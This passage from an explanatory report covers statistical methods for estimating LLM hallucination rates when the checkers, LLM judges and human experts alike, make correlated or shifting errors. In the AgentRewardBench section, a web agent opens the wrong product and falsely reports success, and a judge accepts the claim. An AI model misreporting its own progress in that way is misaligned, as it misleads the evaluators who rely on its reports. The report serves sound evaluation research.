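| One | 2,716 | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| None | 4,920 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **Estimated rate** | | **23.6%** | **22.4%** | **20.0%** |

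Majority vote overestimates the rate of false claims because many of the claims with two flags are true. The loop corrects this once it has estimated how often the checkers flag true claims.

Each round improves the fit, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Asselineau and colleagues guarded against this by running their procedure from 100 different starting points when they used latent class models to evaluate five tests for campylobacter.

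### When checkers share mistakes

Suppose three checkers are perfect except for a shared misconception that makes them pass 4 in 10 false claims. If 10% of all claims are false, all three checkers flag the same 6% and pass the other 94%. The model then estimates that 6% of claims are false and that every checker is perfect. Adding more checkers with the same misconception would only make the estimate look more certain.

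Shared false alarms have the opposite effect, raising the estimate. The three checkers that could measure a 1% rate so precisely would give 2.0% if they also all flagged the same true claims, and those made up one in every 100 claims checked. This could happen if they all consult the same outdated website.

Checkers can make correlated errors even without a common source, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose 20% of claims are false. Each of three checkers catches 95% of the easier half of the false claims and 45% of the harder half, and wrongly flags 5% of true claims. Apart from the effect of difficulty, their errors are unrelated. When one checker misses a false claim, it is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to miss it too. The three-checker formula then estimates that 14.4% of claims are false instead of 20%, and that each checker catches 87% of false claims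 instead of 70%.

The tester could not detect the problem from the data. With three checkers, finding the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers from the data, which leaves none to test the assumption. In this example, the model reproduces every pattern of verdicts exactly.

Pepe and Janes show the same problem in real data, from 666 results on three hearing tests. A gold standard was available, so they could compare the model's answers with the facts:

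| | Gold standard | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 42% | 54% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 66%, 62%, 75% | 84%, 76%, 90% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 60%, 64%, 46% | 87%, 87%, 69% |

The tests were poor, with Youden indexes between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model estimated indexes between 0.59 and 0.71 because it treated agreement between the tests as evidence of accuracy. When all three tests were negative, the model estimated a less than 1% chance of impairment, but 23% of these cases were impaired.

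### Nine judges, two effective votes

LLM judges are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. As an earlier section described, three LLM judges on HealthBench repeated another judge's mistakes about twice as often as chance would predict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a whole panel.

The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority choice as the correct answer.

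Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation]

Here *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

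All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The real panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as its best judge (71.8%). Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, and measures of disagreement can't detect unanimous errors, because they are zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

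The Dawid-Skene model did not solve the problem. It labelled 70.7% of the pairs correctly, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 0.1 percentage points below the majority vote's to 0.8 above it.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

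Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so even nine perfect judges would appear to make identical mistakes. This is a serious concern here because at least 80% of the human labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. When Kohli looked at those 179 alone, the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67. The number was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Ambiguous questions therefore seem to explain only a small part of the result.

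Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these sentence tasks. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer is defined as the one most of them chose. The judges are older models and none of the tasks is fact-checking, so the 2.18 figure can't be assumed to hold for other panels.

### Asking one judge ten times

A tester with a single judge might ask it about each claim several times and treat the verdicts as if they came from separate checkers. If the verdicts were independent, three per claim would be enough. Because the same judge gives every verdict, there would be only three unknowns (its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of claims that are false), and the tester would have three numbers to estimate them from: the shares of claims flagged once, twice and three times.

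Zhang and Martinez tested this in the 2026 revision of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions as correct or incorrect, ten times per answer, and people had labelled the same answers. One of the three prompts withheld the reference answer. Seven models, three prompts and two sets of questions gave 42 combinations.

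Judges mostly gave the same verdict when they assessed an answer again. On the set in which half of the answers were correct, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate (the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate) in all 42 combinations, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for sensitivity never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

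Zhang and Martinez replace this with a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the chance of a flag vary from one wrong answer to another instead of being the same for all of them. The chances follow a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped, lopsided or U-shaped. The judge's sensitivity is still the average chance of a flag over all wrong answers, and its false-alarm rate is still the average over all correct ones. The model adds one unknown, the correlation between repeated verdicts, which sets how widely the chances vary.

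Zhang and Martinez prove that with four unknowns and four verdicts per answer, two different solutions can fit the data equally well. Five verdicts give a unique solution in almost every case. Having as many equations as unknowns is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a unique solution.

The new model's intervals were much more honest. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the correct value about 90% of the time. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 points for the old model, so they often revealed little. How well the model estimated the share of correct answers depended mainly on the judge's Youden index:

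| Youden index of the judge | Combinations | Average error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 3 points |

The model assumes that the index is positive, but it was zero or negative in seven combinations, none of which included the reference answer. The model also underestimated the error rate in simulations with high correlation. When 70% of the answers were wrong, it estimated about 65% at a correlation of 0.75 and 62% at 0.90. Many of the real judges had correlations in that range.

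Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. If the judge passes a false claim ten times out of ten, its verdicts are identical to those on an obviously true claim. The beta-binomial model uses the claims with mixed verdicts to estimate how many such mistakes there are, so its estimate depends on the shape of the beta curve it assumes.

### Models that allow for shared errors

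Statisticians have developed many latent class models that allow for correlated errors between checkers. A common approach adds a hidden quantity for each case, such as its difficulty, that makes several tests more likely to err on it together. Asselineau and colleagues compared three versions on their 623 patients. They could reject the model with independent errors, because it predicted 34 patients with five positive results when there were 41. They could also reject a model in which errors were correlated across all five tests. They chose a version in which only the three tests based on immune reactions had correlated errors, which predicted 40 such patients.

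They had a biological reason to suspect those three tests, which may react to the same bacterial proteins. Testers have less evidence about which LLM judges to suspect. In Kohli's panel, even sharing a developer barely affected the correlation between judges. Even the campylobacter model only just passed the goodness-of-fit checks, and two pairs of diagnostic tests still seemed more closely related than it allowed.

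Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, avoid having to choose which judges share errors. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Let *x*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if judge *j* flags a claim and 0 if it passes it. For false claims, the chance of a given pattern of verdicts is proportional to:

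exp(Σ *h*<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>jk</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>k</sub>)

Each *h*<sub>j</sub> reflects how readily judge *j* flags a claim. Each pair of judges has a *w*<sub>jk</sub>, and a positive value makes it more likely that both flag the same claim. True claims have their own *h* values, and either share the *w* values or have separate ones. If every *w* is zero, the judges err independently and the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

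Separate *w* values matter when judges agree for different reasons on true and false claims. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in some such cases, a method that assumes the judges are independent keeps making mistakes no matter how many judges it has, even though each judge is better than chance. The correct model's errors shrink towards zero as judges are added.

They tested the approach with six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. Each figure is the share of items labelled correctly.

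| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, shared *w* | Ising, separate *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are larger than any Kohli found from better ways of combining votes. But on summaries, the task closest to fact-checking, the best method was still wrong about a third of the time. About half of the summaries were accurate, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. The results also concern labels for individual items, and a method can improve those labels but still misjudge the overall rate.

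Estimating the extra terms also requires more judges. With separate *w* values, three judges give 13 unknowns but only 7 numbers from the data to estimate them. Five judges give 31 of each, and six give 43 unknowns and 63 numbers. Balasubramanian and colleagues had enough judges by this count, but their proofs cover the ideal version of the method, not the approximate procedure that fits it to data.

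Albert and Dodd (2004) point out in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the estimates depend on which form of shared error a model assumes, and that the data can rarely show which form is right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions each fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

The three checkers with a shared misconception show why. All three flag the same 6% of claims and no others. The true rate of false claims could be 6% if the checkers are perfect, 10% if they all miss the same 40% of false claims, or 3% if half of their flags are shared false alarms. More verdicts of the same kind could not distinguish these explanations.

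A few trusted labels can help a lot. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in later work that when a small percentage of cases have gold-standard results, the estimates hardly depend on the assumed form of shared error. Zhang and Martinez found that, for repeated verdicts from judges that were better than chance, labels for 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 points to 3. That overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones matched the full set.

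### Reporting a range

A tester who doesn't want to assume a form of shared error can report the full range of rates compatible with the verdicts. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without further assumptions this range is always 0% to 100%, however many judges there are. Their proof relies on the fact that any pattern of verdicts could come from judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, in which case it would be compatible with any true rate.

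Assuming that judges flag false claims at least as often as true ones doesn't help, because this still allows judges that are no better than chance. For the same reason, if a method always reports a single confidence interval, and that interval must contain the true rate 95% of the time under every possible form of shared error, then the interval has to be 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

These results may seem too pessimistic, since nobody thinks that a good LLM judge answers at random. But to rule that out, a tester has to say how accurate the judge is at minimum, and the evidence for this must come from outside the panel. Let *a* be the lowest plausible sensitivity and *b* the lowest plausible specificity. Then:

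(apparent rate + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true rate ≤ apparent rate / *a*

Suppose earlier tests with trusted labels show that a judge flags at least 80% of false claims and passes at least 95% of true ones. If it flags 12% of a model's claims, then between 7.4% and 15% of the model's claims are false. A second judge, which flags at least 70% of false claims and passes at least 98% of true ones, flags 9% of the same claims, giving a range of 7.1% to 12.9%. Both ranges must contain the actual share of false claims, so it is between 7.4% and 12.9%. This holds however strongly the judges' errors are correlated, provided that the minimum accuracies are right for these claims. Sampling error would widen the range somewhat. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the minimums would have to be wrong.

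Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also advise testers to record which judge gave each verdict instead of only counting votes, because two flags from the most reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from the least reliable. In their example, with three LLMs labelling toxic text, using each judge's own minimum accuracy made the range about half as wide.

Ameur and colleagues instead start with the three-judge solution and ask how far the covariances and the third moment could be from their values under independence. In a simulated example, the true success rate of an AI agent was 52.5%, and the solution that assumed independence gave 50.2%. Allowing for as much shared error as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing for half as much gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Both ranges contain the true rate, but the tester must decide how much shared error to allow for and can't determine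 that from the judges' verdicts. They therefore recommend a random human audit whenever there is money for one, with the panel as a supplementary check.

### Whether the hidden class is truth

Pepe and Janes also object that a latent class model never defines the disease it is supposed to detect. It divides patients into the two groups that best explain the test results, and researchers then call one group "diseased". If the tests all respond to something else, such as antibodies left by an earlier infection, the model may sort patients by that instead.

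The same can happen with claims. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of answers when instructed to check faithfulness to the reference, mostly because the answers contained details missing from the reference. Three judges with the same instructions would probably agree on most of those flags. A latent class model would then divide the answers into those that go beyond the reference and those that don't. Its accuracy estimates for the judges would be high, and correct for that distinction, but the estimated share of answers that go beyond the reference would be about twice the share that were false.

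LLM judges might also agree because a claim sounds plausible or appears on many websites. Both are related to truth but can mislead, especially with popular misconceptions, which are plausible and widely repeated but false. A tester can find out what a model's two classes represent by checking a sample of claims from each against good evidence, but this requires the trusted labels that the method was meant to avoid.

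## Do a checker's error rates carry over from one model to another?

A medical test usually detects severe illness more reliably than mild illness, so its sensitivity depends on which patients take it. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that studying too narrow a range of patients could make a test look better than it was. They thought this had contributed to early optimism about two tests that later disappointed doctors, including one that measured a protein some cancers release into the blood.

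Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases have no sharp boundary, and that tests most often misclassify people near the cut-off. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares infected hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% in the general population. They also cite a real exercise test for heart disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

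False claims also range from obvious to subtle. "Marie Curie was born in Madrid" is easier to catch than a treaty date wrong by one day. Suppose a checker catches 95% of obvious false claims and 45% of subtle ones. If 80% of a model's false claims are obvious, the checker's sensitivity is 85%. If only 20% are obvious, the same checker's sensitivity is 55%. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so calibrating a checker on an older model may lead us to overstate how much newer ones have improved.

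### Two results that seem to conflict

As discussed earlier, Lee and colleagues found that the Rogan-Gladen correction for a checker's errors stays unbiased when the calibration set differs from the claims under test, but Ameur and colleagues show it failing badly in that situation. Both results are right because they concern different kinds of difference between the calibration set and the test claims.

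Lee and colleagues varied only the share of wrong answers and kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets. Ameur and colleagues changed the kind of output, and the judge's accuracy changed with it. In the example above, a tester could calibrate the checker on the model whose errors are 80% obvious, then correct the measured error rate of any other model with the same mix of obvious and subtle errors, whether 2% or 50% of its claims were false. The correction would fail for the model with mostly subtle errors, even if both models were wrong equally often.

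In practice, the share of errors and the kind of error may well change together from one model to another. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may also respond to the length or style of an answer.

### How large the error is

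Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains in the corrected rate, even with unlimited data. They state it for success rates, but it has the same form for false claims. Let *p* be the tested model's true rate. Then:

bias = [*p* × (sensitivity on this model − calibration sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (calibration specificity − specificity on this model)] / calibration Youden index

The part multiplied by *p* comes from false claims. If the checker catches fewer of them than it did in calibration, this part is negative and the corrected rate is too low. The part multiplied by 1 − *p* comes from true claims. If the checker wrongly flags more of them than it did in calibration, the corrected rate is too high. Dividing by the Youden index magnifies both errors. When the model is rarely wrong, *p* is small, so a mismatch in specificity again matters far more than one in sensitivity.

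Suppose a tester calibrates the checker on model A and then uses it to compare A with model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Share of false claims that are obvious | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 55% |
| Specificity | 97% | 97% |
| Apparent rate | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 8.0% | 6.3% |

The bias for B is 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.85) / 0.82, or −3.7 percentage points, so B looks more truthful than A when it is less truthful. In general, if B has the higher true rate, the corrected rates are in the wrong order exactly when:

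bias for A − bias for B > true rate of B − true rate of A

Here the left side is 3.7 points and the right side is 2. With these true rates, the order reverses whenever fewer than about 47% of B's false claims are obvious. Correcting both models' apparent rates with the same error rates cannot restore the true order, because the correction subtracts the same number from each and divides each by the same positive number.

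Ameur and colleagues point out that taking the majority of several verdicts makes a judge more accurate where it is usually right and less accurate where it is usually wrong. With three independent verdicts per claim, the example checker would catch 99% of obvious false claims but only 43% of subtle ones, so the two models' error rates would differ even more.

### Evidence from AI agents

Ameur and colleagues also tried the correction on their partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, where random audits had kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so a small calibration set couldn't explain any failure. The corrected success rate was wrong by up to 24.5 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. None of the 250 runs ranked the four agents correctly. The researchers chose how much the agents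 differed, so the simulation shows how badly the correction can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Real agents show a milder version of the problem. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 attempts at website tasks by agents based on four models. Experts labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and a GPT-4o judge assessed the same attempts. The table gives the success rates on the test tasks, and separately on WebArena, which uses copies of sites such as shops and forums. (Llama 3.3 can't process images, so it skipped one set of tasks.)

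| Model behind the agent | Experts, all tasks | Judge, all tasks | Experts, WebArena | Judge, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 22.4% | 27.6% |

Across all tasks, the judge overstated success by 0.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the agent. On WebArena, it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The percentages imply that each agent had 78 WebArena tasks, so the judge's ranking is based on a difference of two tasks and the experts' on a difference of seven. A second expert agreed with 89.3% of the labels for GPT-4o on WebArena, so the experts' ranking isn't certain either.

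WebArena's own rule-based checker also wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, even though it understated success and the judge overstated it. The rule-based checker rejects some correct answers over their wording, such as a full sentence when the expected answer is only "Acadia National Park".

Lù and colleagues found that the judge often accepted an agent's account of what it had done. In one task, the Qwen agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and the judge accepted the claim. An agent that confidently reports false progress is likely to get more undeserved passes than one that reports its failures.

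The length of an attempt may also affect a judge's error rates. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data, which they did not rerun. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, which included attempts that hit a length limit. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other three agents gave errors from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points. These figures don't show that length itself causes the errors, and they concern task success, not factual claims.

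### Evidence from question answering

Fiedler ran a test closer to factuality. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final choice or an answer key, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers alone, as a tester with labels for only one model might do. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge:

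| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were wrong | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Answers that the judge flagged | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 75.6% | 42.3% |

Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the published error rates, the bias formula predicts an overestimate of about 46 points for Gemma, nearly all from false alarms. The actual overestimate was 52 points, and sampling error probably explains the difference. With labels for both models, PPI++, the refined form of prediction-powered inference, ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead as 14 to 15 points.

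Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's Youden index separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that they can, because two models can have the same index but different error rates. If the 85%/97% checker's sensitivity were 2 points lower on a second model and its specificity 2 points higher, the index would be the same, but correcting with the first model's error rates would give a result 2.4 points too low at any true rate.

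Fiedler's engineering questions show that this can happen in practice. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in the index included zero, even though the judge caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. Shared calibration put Gemma's lead at 20.8 points when it was really 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is a better check, and Fiedler also advises testers to report both. Either check requires human labels for every model, so sharing a calibration set saves much less work.

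The judges in these tests were weak, with Youden indexes between 0.09 and 0.67, but the study by Valjakka and colleagues shows a similar problem with a much better judge and ordinary factual questions. GPT-5.4, with the correctness prompt, passed 73% of Mistral-7B's correct answers. The pooled figures imply that it passed about 90% of the other two models' correct answers, while its sensitivity to wrong answers was nearly the same for all three. Correcting Mistral's apparent rate of wrong answers with the judge's error rates on the other two models would raise it from 59% to about 63%, further from the human annotator's figure of 51%.

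### Do judges favour their own family?

An LLM judge's error rates may also change when it judges its own outputs or a related model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met criteria that a program could also check, such as "no commas". For each judge, they divided its miss rate on its own outputs by its miss rate on unrelated models' outputs. A ratio above 1 means the judge overlooks a larger share of its own failures than of unrelated models' failures.

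On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On coding problems, most ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

A high ratio can occur without favouritism. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code, and may misunderstand the problem again when it judges that code. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that judges wrongly favour their own answers mainly on tasks they do badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four well-known studies and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. Someone correcting a hallucination rate doesn't need to settle the cause, because the extra misses bias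 the rate either way.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor responses from related models. Judges from four open families compared pairs of responses, and none judged its own responses. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. A simpler calculation, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made the Qwen judge look heavily biased, largely because Qwen's responses were the strongest. Judges also found their own family's text more predictable, and allowing for this reduced the estimated same-family preference by 61%.

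The direction of the bias varies by judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. On HealthBench's medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The bias affected accuracy criteria less than communication criteria, so it may be smaller on factuality tests.

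A moderate self-preference would distort a hallucination rate less than the differences Fiedler found. Suppose the example checker misses 15% of other models' false claims and 22.5% of its own, a ratio of 1.5. If 10% of its own claims are false, correcting with the error rates measured on other models gives 9.1%. Using a judge from a different family should avoid most of this bias. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges from several families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

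### Calibrating separately for each kind of claim

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring a judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. The tester corrects the rate within each group, then averages the results, weighting each group by how often the tested model produces that kind of answer.

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% on short answers, but 70% and 90% on long ones. Short answers make up 80% of model A's output and only 20% of model B's. Both models get 10% of their short answers and 10% of their long answers wrong. If the tester corrects both models' results using the checker's overall error rates on A's answers, B's estimated error rate is 13.8%. Correcting short and long answers separately gives 10% for both models.

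This works only if the checker has the same error rates on both models within each group, so it doesn't remove self-preference. The tester must also sort every claim into a group without knowing whether it is true. The tester can do this by length or topic, but not by whether a falsehood is obvious or subtle, because a tester who could recognise subtle falsehoods wouldn't need the checker.

Finer groups make the assumption more plausible but require many more labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, one for each combination of four lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use. They counted a group as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures.

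| Calibration labels | Share of the tested agent's work in covered groups | Average error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 points |

By comparison, checking a random 12% of the agent's own attempts gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. The number of attempts isn't reported, so we can't directly compare how many labels the two methods need. Grouping needs even more labels when errors are rare. If 1% of claims are false, finding five false ones in each of 48 groups would take about 24,000 random labels.

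When some groups of attempts have no usable calibration data, the tester can still report a range for the success rate. In one example by Ameur and colleagues, such groups made up 20% of an agent's attempts, and successes in the other groups made up another 44.5%. The agent's success rate therefore had to be between 44.5%, if every attempt in the uncalibrated groups failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to all attempts gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

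### Publishing possible ranks

Ranges often overlap, and then the data don't support a single ranking. Ameur and colleagues recommend giving each model the set of ranks it could have. If rank 1 is the lowest hallucination rate, the limits are:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models whose whole range is below this model's

worst possible rank = number of models − number whose whole range is above this model's

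For four models, the results might be:

| Model | Range for the hallucination rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% to 4% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 3% to 6% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 5% to 9% | 2 to 3 |
| D | 10% to 14% | 4 |

A leaderboard based on the midpoint of each range would put A ahead of B, but the true rates could be 4% for A and 3% for B. The data do show that A is better than C and that D is the worst.

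All the intervals need to be right at the same time. Four separate 95% intervals could all be right as little as 80% of the time, and using 98.75% intervals raises that minimum to 95%. Ameur and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which they shifted the centres of the intervals by 2.5 points, in alternating directions, to imitate systematic errors. The rank sets always contained every true rank, whereas sorting by the centres never produced the correct order.

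The intervals must also account for related test items. In another simulation, eight equally good systems attempted 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating every task as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs, while treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. Claims from the same response should also be grouped, because one misunderstanding can make several of them false.

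## What changes when the AI knows more than the people checking it?

Every correction described so far depends at some point on people who can tell whether a claim is true. Judging claims gets harder when the AI has read more than they have and writes faster than they can check. In the most direct test, specialists checking AI-written research reports in their own fields got only 61% of a set of hidden test claims right.

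### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied deep research reports, which are long answers that an AI system writes after searching the web and reading many sources. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student proposed six research questions on subjects in which they had published, and AI systems wrote reports on these questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies about five students.

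The specialists labelled sentences as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew they had to pass these to receive full pay. For most of the tests, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and planted an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or applying a finding to cases it didn't cover. The true test sentences were narrow statements that the cited source clearly backed.

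The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden items correctly (60.8%). But 120 of the items were planted errors, so this figure mainly measures how well the specialists detected errors, and someone who rejected every item would have scored 84%. The specialists caught at least 64 of the planted errors (53%), if they accepted all 23 true items, and at most 87 (73%), if they rejected all 23.

Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be much higher than 61%. Apart from the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who caught 53% of false claims and passed every true one would label 87% of those claims correctly. An answer key built from those labels would still be a poor basis for estimating a hallucination rate, because it would miss nearly half of the errors.

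A pilot study suggests why specialists miss so much. A difficult claim could take hours to check, and annotators' attention faded over a long report. Their expertise was also very narrow. An annotator who worked on training language models by trial and error did worse on a report about models that look up documents, and vice versa. Adding a second annotator often didn't help, because annotators working slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first. This deference raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

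### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues propose treating the answer key as a draft that AI checkers can challenge. They call the method *audit-then-score*:

1. An AI checker labels every claim in the key.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the evidence behind the existing label, and changes the label if the new evidence is stronger.
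4. The researchers score the checker against the revised key.

The specialists first labelled the claims unaided, then audited three checkers in turn without knowing how good each one was. DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checking agent.

| Round | Checker | Accuracy on hidden items | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | General search agent with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
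| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first round. Auditing fewer disputes would have taken less. In a replay of the data, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round gave 89.5% accuracy after the third, and auditing a quarter gave 76.2%.

The published shares for the first audit imply these counts for the hidden items:

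| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right at first | 64 | 23 |
| Specialist wrong at first | 40 | 16 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of the 23 mistaken ones. Their final answers were more accurate than their original ones (61%) and the checker's (73%), so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 items that both they and the checker had got wrong. Those errors could be found only if a later checker got the item right. After the third audit, 13 of the 143 items were still wrong.

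Audit-then-score, like discrepant analysis, re-examines only disputed labels, so on ordinary claims nobody can count the errors that the specialists and all three checkers share. The hidden items probably understate how common shared errors are. The specialists and the first checker were both wrong on 16 hidden items, and about 15 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. But the researchers had just invented the planted errors, so no website repeats them. Natural errors often come from a misleading source, which a specialist and a checker may both find and believe.

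The rise to 90.9% also has no comparison group. The specialists looked at many of the claims up to four times, and no one measured how much they would have improved by rechecking without an AI's help. The auditors also saw each checker's verdict, which risks incorporation bias.

Another problem is that some checkers are scored against a key they challenged. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the final key, while the best of the other agents scored 69.1% and SAFE, an older search-based checker, scored 55.9%. SAFE could not dispute labels, so the comparison favours DeepFact-Eval by an unknown amount. But helping to revise the key can't explain the whole lead, because the agent from the first audit also did so and scored only 68.8%.

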